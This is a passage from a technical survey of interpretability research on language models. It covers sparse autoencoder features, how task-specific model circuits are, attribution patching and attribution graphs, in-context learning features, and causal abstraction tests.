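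The evidence for topic binding is more tentative. One pair of features seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with the best-performing pairs pushed the text towards the matching topic from the same document, and a language model judged only 2–5% of the results unclear. When the judge used examples from other documents, it rated 53–80% unclear. The features may mark whichever topic is current, but they could also represent an abstract property that is hard to describe.

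In 2026, Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, proposed that SAEs shouldn't have to represent this kind of content with sparse features. They add a small linear part alongside the dictionary:

$$\hat h=c+UVh+\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i$$

The matrix $V$ reduces the activation to 24 numbers, and $U$ maps these back to the size of the residual stream. This part has no sparsity constraint, so it can absorb signals that are active on most tokens. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, adding it reduced the number of dense features by up to 84% and improved the SAE's scores on sparse probing.

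Removing the absorbed content raised next-token loss 7.5-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for removing the top 24 principal components, even though the two spaces are almost the same. Removing the absorbed content also reduced topic classification accuracy from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 sparse features linked to topics had almost no effect. An experiment that removes only sparse features could therefore wrongly suggest that the model has no information about the topic.

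But damage this broad doesn't identify a particular job, which is the power-supply problem again. The 24 numbers aren't natural units either, because replacing $V$ with $MV$ and $U$ with $UM^{-1}$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix, can change all of them without changing the reconstruction. Researchers would have to look within this space for directions with separate jobs, such as tracking position or regulating certainty, and test each one by changing it while holding the others fixed.

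## Comparing tasks: does each one depend on its own parts?

When Hoang and colleagues removed nine features, Gemma 2 2B lost most of its accuracy on a retrieval task, but that result doesn't show whether the model could still do unrelated tasks. To test whether a task has its own parts, researchers remove the parts it uses and measure how much performance drops on other tasks. Most of the studies below remove neurons, attention heads or MLP blocks, and only one also removes SAE features.

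### Measuring specificity

Li and Subramani summarise such comparisons with the specificity gap. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points, after removing the circuit for task $B$. With $n$ tasks in total, the gap for task $A$ is

$$\mathrm{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 40 points. If removing another task's circuit lowers it by 38 points on average, the gap is 2 points, and addition depends on its own circuit hardly more than on the others. If removing another task's circuit lowers it by only 5 points on average, the gap is 35 points, and addition depends much more on its own circuit.

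The gap depends on which tasks are in the set. Suppose removing the circuit for any one of four other tasks lowers the addition score by 5 points. If subtraction is added as a fifth task, and removing its circuit lowers the addition score by 38 points, the average drop rises to 11.6 points. The gap then falls from 35 to 28.4, although nothing about addition has changed.

A large gap can also arise because a task's circuit is unusually big, since removing more of a model does more damage. A double dissociation helps to rule this out. It requires that removing task $A$'s circuit harms $A$ much more than $B$, and that removing task $B$'s circuit harms $B$ much more than $A$. If $A$ simply had the bigger circuit, removing it should harm both tasks more than removing $B$'s circuit does. If $A$ were just more fragile, both removals should harm $A$ more than $B$.

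The idea comes from the study of brain damage. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, cite patients who had lost much of their grammar but could still do arithmetic with a nested structure. This alone could just mean that arithmetic is more robust. Patients who kept their grammar but lost their arithmetic would complete the double dissociation.

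### Finding the parts for a task

Researchers usually find a task's parts with pairs of prompts. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To test one neuron, a researcher can copy its activation from the second prompt into a run on the first, then record how far the model's preference for "are" falls. This method, called activation patching, needs a separate run for every part, which is impractical for a model with a million neurons.

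Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If $a_c(x)$ is the activation of part $c$ on the original prompt, $a_c(x')$ is its activation on the altered prompt, and $L$ measures support for the correct answer, the score is

$$s_c=\big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and raising it by 1 raises $L$ by 0.2. The score is $(1-3)\times0.2=-0.4$, so patching the neuron should lower $L$ by about 0.4. A neuron gets a large score only if its activation differs between the prompts and changing it affects the answer.

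This estimate can fail when an activation's effect has levelled off. Suppose $L$ rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching lowers $L$ by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the score is zero. A variant called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. With activations of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the change of 3 gives an estimated fall of 1.2, much closer to the true fall of 1. Another variant, relevance patching (RelP), modifies the gradient calculation to treat attention patterns and some other quantities as constants.

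All these methods give a score of zero to a part whose activation is the same on both prompts. A neuron that detects arithmetic problems would be equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it would score zero even if the model's answer depended on it. The circuits therefore contain parts whose activations differ between the two prompts, and can miss general-purpose parts that several tasks share.

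### Specific neurons, unspecific blocks

Li and Subramani studied five models, each with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest scores as that example's circuit. A task's circuit contains the parts that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. To test a circuit, they set its activations to zero.

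| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Neurons, with low reuse and a large gap, show the reverse of the pattern for heads and blocks.

The gap for heads and MLP blocks is near zero partly because these circuits contain so much of the model. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so the 10% limit allows about 24 parts. In EAP-IG's circuits, nearly all of these were MLP blocks. Removing any task's circuit therefore removed most of the model's MLP blocks, which would damage almost any task. It also left too few blocks outside the circuit to build a control of the same type and size, so the necessity scores for these circuits are hard to interpret. RelP's circuits had a more even mix of heads and blocks,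 and their gap was about 13 points in the two Gemma models but close to zero in the other three.

Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the parts they share and the parts found in only one. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. So addition seems to have some parts of its own, even at the level of whole heads and blocks.

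In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and 3 attention heads appeared in all six circuits. One of the heads directed most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in indirect object identification. This head may perform the same function in several tasks, such as collecting the words that determine the answer. Li and Subramani looked only at its attention, so they haven't shown what it does with those words.

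For neurons, differences in circuit size strengthen the evidence for specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons, while the other five circuits have about 2,600 on average. Removing the ARC Challenge circuit eliminated at least 55% of the model's accuracy on that task, while removing the larger circuits eliminated at most 31% on average.

The same differences make the reported overlap between neuron circuits less informative. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both circuits by the number in at least one. The colour task's circuit has about 6,900 neurons, and the ARC Challenge circuit has about 170. Even if the larger circuit contained every neuron in the smaller one, the index would be only $170/6900$, or about 2.5%. A value near zero therefore doesn't show that the two tasks use different neurons.

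Two tasks don't fit the general pattern. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification didn't change accuracy on that task. On Boolean logic, four of the five models answered only 57–72% of questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%, so their accuracy could not fall far before reaching chance.

The attribution methods EAP-IG and RelP also produced quite different head-and-block circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 on average. Changing the method can therefore change a circuit more than changing the task does. However, both methods produced large specificity gaps for neurons, so that result doesn't depend on which method is used.

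### What happens with SAE features

Li and Subramani repeated the comparison in Gemma 2 2B, using SAE features from every layer of the residual stream as the parts. The features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for heads and blocks. The model lost 28.3% more of its normal accuracy on a task when that task's own features were removed than when another task's were, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

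On three tasks, Li and Subramani also tried dictionaries four times as large, which should split general features into even narrower ones. Reuse stayed about the same on two of these tasks and fell slightly on addition. This gives little support to the idea that splitting was the main reason reuse was low, although the smaller dictionaries may already have split the features that mattered.

Results on indirect object identification suggest another reason for low reuse. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred across examples, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed the highest-scoring features for each example, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the prompt's template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

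A model can therefore follow a consistent procedure even if it reuses few features across prompts. The stream has to carry information about whichever name is the answer, such as "Mary" in one prompt and "John" in another. The same attention heads could move either name to the end of the prompt, even though the two names involve different features. To find such a procedure, researchers would have to look at how the model handles the features as well as which ones are active.

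### Four domains in larger models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They divided the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, because research links these to different networks in the human brain. For each task, they measured every neuron's attribution score at the last token of each prompt, added up the scores over all the examples, and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals.

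Pairs of tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap, the clusters closely matched the four domains (adjusted Rand index of 0.78).

Since all the sets for a model are the same size, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons, and 3.0% means about 6%. So most of a task's top neurons don't appear in the set for a related task. Tasks from different domains also share more top neurons than the word "modular" suggests, because random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%.

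Han and colleagues then took the neurons for one task and disrupted them while the model did another. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the altered version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. The table shows the results by domain:

| Source of the neurons | Number of tasks | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
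|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain had equal weight, the average would be about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

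The clearest double dissociation is between language and the other domains. Disrupting the language neurons barely affected reasoning, and disrupting the neurons for other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. After they removed language neurons from Qwen2.5-32B, its answer had correct physics but faulty grammar. Removing physical reasoning neurons had the opposite effect. The averages in the table are much better evidence, because this example is a single question and they removed the top 5% of neurons to make the effect visible.

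### Do the domains reflect reasoning or vocabulary?

Han and colleagues ran two controls to check whether tasks in the same domain grouped together only because their prompts use similar words.

The first used GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the rest, but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. This is evidence that the prompts alone don't produce the pattern. However, GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem. Attribution patching identifies neurons that make the answers differ, so it would find little in GPT-2 whether the domains in larger models reflect reasoning or vocabulary.

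For the other control, they clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of by their neurons. The best of four similarity measures gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, about half the value for neurons. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they accounted for prompt similarity. The remaining effect was 0.14 standard deviations when they measured similarity by the meaning of whole sentences, and 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three measures. The meaning of the prompts may therefore explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

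Neither control accounts for the vocabulary of the answers. Physical tasks have answers such as "floats" and "breaks", social tasks have answers such as "proud" and "immoral", and arithmetic tasks have numbers. Han and colleagues measured the neurons at the position just before the answer, where neurons that promote particular words should have a large effect. Two arithmetic tasks could therefore share neurons because both produce numbers, even if the model calculated them differently.

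This can't easily explain the whole result, because the formal tasks also include logical statements and code that returns the names of fruit, and their average overlap was 14.2%. Still, a stronger control would give tasks from different domains the same possible answers, such as "yes" or "no" for questions about both sinking objects and hurt feelings.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Two studies find that the top neurons for one kind of task matter much less to a different kind, though their overall conclusions differ. Li and Subramani conclude that circuits often fail to isolate what is distinctive about a task, while Han and colleagues conclude that language models are modular.

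In both studies, specificity is concentrated in the highest-scoring neurons. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons on each example instead of the top 10%, the gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from the top 0.05% to the top 5%, within-domain overlap fell from 5.4 to 1.4 times the cross-domain overlap.

The apparent conflict comes mostly from the size of the parts tested. Han and colleagues didn't test whole attention heads or MLP blocks, so their results don't contradict the near-zero gap that Li and Subramani found for these. Han and colleagues found that different domains rely on different neurons within the same middle and late layers, so removing a whole MLP block from one of these layers would remove neurons for several domains at once.

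Averaging over examples probably explains why Han and colleagues could identify a set of neurons for each task even though Li and Subramani found little reuse. Suppose one neuron has a score of 10 on 30% of examples and 0 on the rest, while another has a score of 2 on every example. Their averages are 3 and 2, so Han and colleagues' method would rank the first neuron higher. Li and Subramani would exclude the first neuron because it matters in fewer than half of the examples. Han and colleagues don't report how often their neurons recur across examples, so we can't tell whether larger models are more consistent or the averages hide the variation.

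Removing the few neurons that do recur still did considerable harm in Li and Subramani's experiments, so a small core of neurons may matter throughout a task, while many of the others matter only on particular examples.

The choice of tasks also matters. Li and Subramani tested whether a task depends on its own circuit. Han and colleagues only tested whether a task depends on the neurons of other tasks, so their results are stronger evidence for domain-specific parts than for task-specific ones. Li and Subramani had one closely related pair of tasks, the two ARC sets, whose neuron circuits overlapped substantially, which fits what Han and colleagues found within domains.

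A task's name can also misdescribe what its circuit does. Li and Subramani created altered prompts for the ARC questions by reordering the answer options. This changes the letter of the correct option but not the science, so the circuit is likely to contain parts that track the letter. Parts that supply the scientific knowledge may get low scores.

The type of ablation affects the size of the damage more than its pattern. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from the altered prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, as Ahmad and colleagues' analysis of doses would predict. When Han and colleagues used average activations in Qwen2.5-32B instead, the within-domain drop shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0 for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning, but within-domain effects remained larger than cross-domain ones. Li and Subramani also found similar specificity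 gaps whether they replaced activations with zeros or averages, so the type of ablation doesn't explain why the two studies reached different conclusions.

### Arithmetic and language

Kisako and colleagues studied ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their circuits consist of edges, connections that carry the output of one head or MLP block to another. An edge is a finer unit than a block because two tasks can use the same block through different edges.

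They tested whether the circuit for one task was sufficient for another. While the model did task $A$, they kept the edges in the circuit for task $B$ intact and gave all the other edges their values from an altered prompt. If $m_B$ is the support for the correct answer in this run, $m$ is the support in a normal run and $m'$ is the support on the altered prompt, the score is the average of

$$\frac{m_B-m'}{m-m'}$$

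over the examples. A score of 1 means that the circuit for $B$ fully supports task $A$, and 0 means that it does no better than the altered prompt.

The circuit for sums written in numerals worked well for sums written in words, and vice versa, although the two tasks used different vocabulary in both their prompts and their answers. This makes it less likely that answer vocabulary explains everything Han and colleagues found, at least for arithmetic.

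Kisako and colleagues also had the model calculate $2*1+3$ and write the same expression out in words. The circuits for the two tasks had little overlap. Because the task changes but the material stays the same, this is close to the comparison that the earlier studies of spatial tasks lacked. However, the main experiments score only the first token of each answer, so they compare calculation only with turning the first number into a word.

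Arithmetic circuits generally gave little support to grammar tasks, and vice versa. Kisako and colleagues' most direct test for a shared mechanism compared two tasks that both require working out a structure. For $6+2*5$, the model had to identify the operation to do first. For a sentence such as "many students study", it had to find the main word of the innermost phrase. Neither task's circuit could perform the other task. This is evidence against a general mechanism for parsing, but the circuits for ordinary arithmetic didn't fully support the arithmetic parsing task either. The models may calculate without a separate parsing step, in which case this pair of tasks can't show whether language and arithmetic share one.

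Some pairs of circuits in the study had few edges in common but still supported each other's tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a small number of edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks, so low overlap doesn't establish independence. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the circuit for writing out an expression could also do a fair amount of arithmetic. This transfer weakened when they let the size of each circuit vary with its task, so they suspect that the circuit had included more edges than its own task needed.

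Earlier work divided tasks more broadly into formal language tasks, which need grammar and knowledge of words, and functional ones, which use language to reason or retrieve facts. Han and colleagues report that Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) found some separation between the circuits for the two groups. But Han and colleagues object that the functional group combines several abilities that rely on different networks in the human brain. If those abilities also rely on different parts of a model, comparing the functional group as a whole with the formal group would hide those differences.

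### The same fact in different question formats

If different tasks use different parts of a model, different ways of asking for the same fact might too. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested language models on facts such as the capital of France, using open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false statements.

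For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask to select a small set of attention heads and neurons. The training objective favoured sets whose removal destroyed the answer and whose restored activations brought it back when the prompt no longer named the country. It also favoured sets for which neither change affected other facts or formats.

Elhelo and colleagues found such sets in all four models they tested. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29–89%, depending on the format, and by at most 8% elsewhere. Restoring the activations recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy. They tested the sets on new wordings of the questions, so the effects weren't specific to the sentences used to learn the masks. They also required the sets for a fact to be disjoint, but the sets hardly overlapped even without this rule.

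These results show that disrupting one format need not disrupt the others, but not that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each format. It could store the fact once and use different parts to retrieve or express it. For example, some parts might write "Paris" after an open question, while others choose the letter B in a multiple-choice test. Removing the parts that write "Paris" would affect only the open question, and restoring them would bring the answer back. Because Elhelo and colleagues trained the masks to be specific, the search would favour such parts over any common store.

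They also looked at how OLMo-3-7B acquired facts during training. If the model kept its facts in one common store, then once it knew a fact in one format, it should also be able to give it in any other format it had learned. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the model couldn't do this at the expected point in training. But they counted a format as learned once the model could reliably retrieve 25% of the facts in it, so some of the failures may have occurred because the model was still learning the format, not because it lacked a separate copy of the fact.

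The separation was also incomplete. Elhelo and colleagues found it harder to isolate the parts for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions than the parts for open questions, where the model had to produce the answer itself. When Gemma-2-9B could reason in writing before answering questions about landmarks, removing the parts for the format in use lowered accuracy by 12–30% instead of 20–72%, while removing the parts for another format lowered it by 11–31% instead of at most 8%. They conclude that written reasoning draws on the parts for several formats. Either account of storage can explain this, since a model that writes "the capital is Paris" before choosing an option has already answered an open question.

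### Separate parts, shared parts or an effect of the unit

The strongest evidence that tasks depend on separate parts of the model is the double dissociation between language and reasoning. Han and colleagues found it in models from several families, and the tasks fell into roughly the expected domains. Kisako and colleagues found a similar division using a different unit and a test of sufficiency. Fragile tasks or large circuits would not easily explain all of these results.

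But these experiments are poorly suited to detecting what tasks have in common. If a part has the same activation on both prompts, attribution patching ignores it, and replacing its activation with the value from the altered prompt has no effect. Han and colleagues also disrupted only a thousandth of the neurons at a time, and every domain may have needed much of what they left intact.

Studies have found direct evidence that tasks share parts. Merullo and colleagues (2024), cited by Li and Subramani, found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect object identification also served a task about the colours of objects. Lan and colleagues (2024) found a common circuit for continuing different kinds of sequence. Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar ways of editing text, and combined them to represent more complex edits.

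Li and Subramani object that overlap alone can't show whether tasks share an algorithm or just use parts that every task needs. In their own experiments, heads and blocks overlapped even between addition and science questions, which share no obvious algorithm. Combining circuits to get a predictable result is better evidence of a reusable operation, because damaging parts that every task needs wouldn't let us predict which edit the combination should perform.

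The third possibility is that the question of whether each task has its own parts has no answer until someone specifies what counts as a part. In the same models and on the same tasks, the specificity gap is 0.7 points when the parts are heads and blocks, but 29.4 points when they are neurons. Changing the attribution method can also replace most of a circuit.

This is right about individual circuits but overstated for the whole pattern. An MLP block might contain some neurons that are necessary only for arithmetic and others that are necessary for every task. Removing the whole block would then give a different gap from removing only the arithmetic neurons, and both gaps would describe the same model correctly.

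The evidence therefore fits shared machinery with small task-specific or domain-specific parts better than it fits complete separation. This conclusion is tentative for features in the residual stream, because those results come from six tasks in a 2-billion-parameter model. A specificity gap also doesn't show whether the features for addition represent the digits, carry out part of the calculation or promote numbers as answers.

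## Tracing what writes a feature and what reads it

Researchers can narrow down an addition feature's role by tracing what writes it and what reads it, because each possible role has a different place in the causal chain from prompt to answer. A digit feature should depend mainly on the tokens of the problem, and features that combine digits should read it. A feature that promotes numbers should depend on the result of the calculation and act mainly on the logits.

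The simplest link between two features can be read directly from the weights. If an early feature has strength $\alpha_s$ and direction $\phi_s$, and a later feature has encoder weights $w_t$, the early feature adds $\alpha_s(\phi_s\cdot w_t)$ to the later feature's input. For example, with a strength of 3 and a dot product of 0.4, it adds 1.2. But the early feature can also act through the attention heads and MLP blocks in between, and those effects vary from prompt to prompt.

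### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to trace these effects in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, summarise it in four steps:

1. Use SAEs to split the model's activations into features.
2. Estimate each feature's effect on a chosen measure of the behaviour.
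3. Keep the features whose effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the connections between the features that remain.

Marks and colleagues include the SAE's reconstruction error, $\varepsilon=h-\hat h$, as part of the circuit. If an error term has a large effect, the dictionary is missing something relevant, but the size of the effect doesn't identify what is missing.

Step 2 uses attribution patching, with features in place of neurons. Step 4 applies the same idea to a pair of features. If $m$ is the measure of the behaviour, $u$ is an earlier feature, $u'$ is its value on the altered prompt and $d$ is a later feature, the effect of $u$ that passes through $d$ is roughly

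$$(u'-u)\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}$$

Suppose $u$ falls from 4 to 1, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 0.2 to $m$. The effect on $m$ through this connection is then $-3\times0.5\times0.2=-0.3$.

To test a circuit, researchers remove everything outside it and calculate its faithfulness. Faithfulness is the same kind of score that Kisako and colleagues used, except that zero corresponds to the model with every feature removed. If the whole model scores 5, the model without features scores 1, and the circuit alone scores 3.4, the faithfulness is $(3.4-1)/(5-1)=0.6$. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit as a whole is sufficient, but it doesn't confirm any single connection. To confirm a connection, a researcher has to change the earlier feature and record what happens to the later one.

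### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trace features through one prompt at a time. They replace a model's MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, which use sparse features to approximate the blocks' outputs. In an 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts.

To study a particular prompt, they add an error term to the copy at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention weights and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The copy then reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt.

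Freezing also makes the links between features linear. Once the attention weights are known, a head only multiplies the stream at each earlier position by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted results, as Zhang and colleagues set out. The input to a feature $t$ is therefore a sum:

$$z_t=b_t+\sum_s \alpha_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $s$ runs over the earlier features, the token embeddings and the error terms (whose strengths count as 1). The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every route from $s$ to $t$ that doesn't pass through another transcoder feature. Each term in the sum over $s$ becomes an arrow, or edge, in the graph.

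Freezing attention weights can hide a feature's role. Suppose the main effect of the copying feature from the "Mrs Okafor" example is to make later heads attend to the first "Mrs" by changing their queries, and so their attention weights. An attribution graph holds those weights fixed, so it would have no edge for this effect. The graph would show that a head carried "Okafor" forward, but not why the head attended there.

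A full graph has too many nodes to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rescale the edges into each node so that their sizes sum to 1. They then calculate each node's influence on the output by multiplying the edges along each path and adding the results. For example, if a node has an edge of 0.5 to a feature, the feature has an edge of 0.6 to the output, and the node also has a direct edge of 0.1 to the output, its influence is $0.5\times0.6+0.1=0.4$. Their default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the influence on the output.

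Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the pruned graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote "Austin". A direct edge also links the Dallas features to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

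The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tested it on that model. Suppressing the Texas features made "Austin" less likely. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", and with British Columbia features it answered "Victoria". These answers are much better evidence for a role than a drop in accuracy, because general damage to the model would not produce the capital of the substituted region. They support the claim that later components use the Texas features to determine which region's capital to retrieve on this prompt.

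Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The published examples are therefore a favourable sample. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so establishing a feature's general role requires graphs or interventions on many prompts.

### Detecting a task and carrying it out

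Kharlapenko and colleagues found features that seem to do different jobs within one task. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it should answer "slow". They worked mainly with Gemma 1 2B, on tasks that included antonyms, translation, grammatical changes and facts about people and places.

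The analysis started from task vectors, which earlier researchers had discovered. Researchers compute a task vector by averaging the residual stream at the arrows over many prompts for the same task. Adding the vector to a prompt with no examples, such as "fast →", makes the model more likely to perform the task. The vector therefore contains information about the task, but researchers can't tell from it which features matter.

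Passing the vector through an SAE gave more than ten active features, most of them irrelevant, and weakened its effect. An average of many activations is unlike the single activations on which the SAE trained. Kharlapenko and colleagues instead searched for feature strengths $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NLL}}(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|_1$$

The first term is the model's prediction error on prompts without examples when it is steered with the rebuilt vector. The second term penalises the use of many features. Across several models, this method removed 50–80% of the active features and kept the vector's effect.

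Many of the features that survived behave like instructions, and Kharlapenko and colleagues call them task-execution features. In ordinary text, an antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. In the task prompts, 90% of these features' total activation falls on the arrows, where the model is about to answer. Steering with one of them usually improves the model's performance on one task or a few closely related ones.

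They then used a modified version of sparse feature circuits to look for what activates these features. They treated a feature at the arrows and the same feature at the answers as separate nodes, so that it could have a different role at each position. They also measured the model's predictions on every example except the first. When they scored only the final answer, task-relevant features often appeared to harm predictions on the other examples, perhaps because simple copying dominated the final prediction.

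The search also found a second group, called task-detection features. About 97% of their activation occurs on the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "small". Steering with them works best at layer 11, one layer earlier than for the execution features. This order is consistent with a chain in which a completed example activates a detection feature, attention carries the information to the next arrow, and an execution feature becomes active there.

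To test the link, Kharlapenko and colleagues paired the strongest detection and execution features for each task. They removed the detection feature's direction, kept the attention patterns fixed and measured the execution feature's activation, which fell substantially on most tasks. The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and changing a verb from the present tense to the "-ing" form. Removing one translation task's detection feature also affected the execution features of other translation tasks.

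This is the most direct evidence so far that features in the stream can play different roles within a task. The experiment measures the effect of one feature on another, so it tests a specific step in the chain. Because it held the attention patterns fixed, the detection features must have acted through what the heads transmit. They may also affect where the heads attend, but this design can't test that.

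But "detection" may be too strong a word for what these features do. One of them responds to countries in ordinary text, and another to verbs ending in "-ing". Such a feature might represent the kind of word that appeared as an answer, whatever the task. The model could still use it to infer the task, since if all the answers so far are countries, the next one probably is too. Consistent with this, removing the circuit for naming a person's language also hurt performance on naming a place's language, which has the same type of answer. A better test would use tasks that share the same answer words but follow different rules.

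The circuits are also incomplete, with an average faithfulness of 0.6 at 500 nodes. The search excluded the first ten of the model's 18 layers, partly because the effect estimates were poor there. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to remove several hundred features to reduce performance as much as Marks and colleagues had by removing a few dozen in their experiments. They often found several features serving the same function, so removing one may understate its role. They found execution features in several models but traced the full circuit in only one, using simple tasks.

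### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

With attribution methods, researchers start from the model and look for an explanation. They can also start from an algorithm and test whether the model implements it, an approach Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two and stores it in a certain part of the stream. An experimenter runs the model on $2+3+4$ and on $5+1+8$, then copies the value of that part from the second run into the first. This is an interchange intervention. The result depends on what the part contains:

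| Content of the part | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | $6+4=10$ |
| First number only | $5+3+4=12$ |
| Final answer | $14$ |
| Nothing the model uses | $9$ |

The predicted output differs between hypotheses, so the test can distinguish roles that would look the same after a removal. Researchers repeat it over many pairs of prompts and report how often the output matches the prediction. If the outputs match for every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler model whose variables respond to interventions in the same way. The test that moved a weekday's position on its circle in Mistral 7B follows the same logic.

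The experimenter has to know where the variable is stored. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2024) learns the location by training a rotation of the activation space until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates gives the predicted outputs. This can find a variable that is spread over many neurons, but the training can also create the effect it was meant to detect.

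Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is $1$ or $-1$ depending on the variable, but nothing reads it. The second controls the output, but it is $0$ on every normal input. Replacing the part of $(-1,0)$ that lies along the diagonal $(1,1)$ with the corresponding part of $(1,0)$ gives $(0,1)$. The second coordinate is now $1$, so the output changes, even though this coordinate never carried the variable. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that explanations most people would accept can also count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

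A broader objection is that a map more flexible than a rotation could make a network appear to run an algorithm it doesn't use. If every prompt leaves a distinct activation, a sufficiently powerful map could work out the whole problem from it. To "set the first sum to 6" in $2+3+4$, the map could replace the activation with that of another problem whose answer is 10. The output would match the prediction even if the network never computed a partial sum. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map connects any network to any algorithm. It also reports 100% agreement on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

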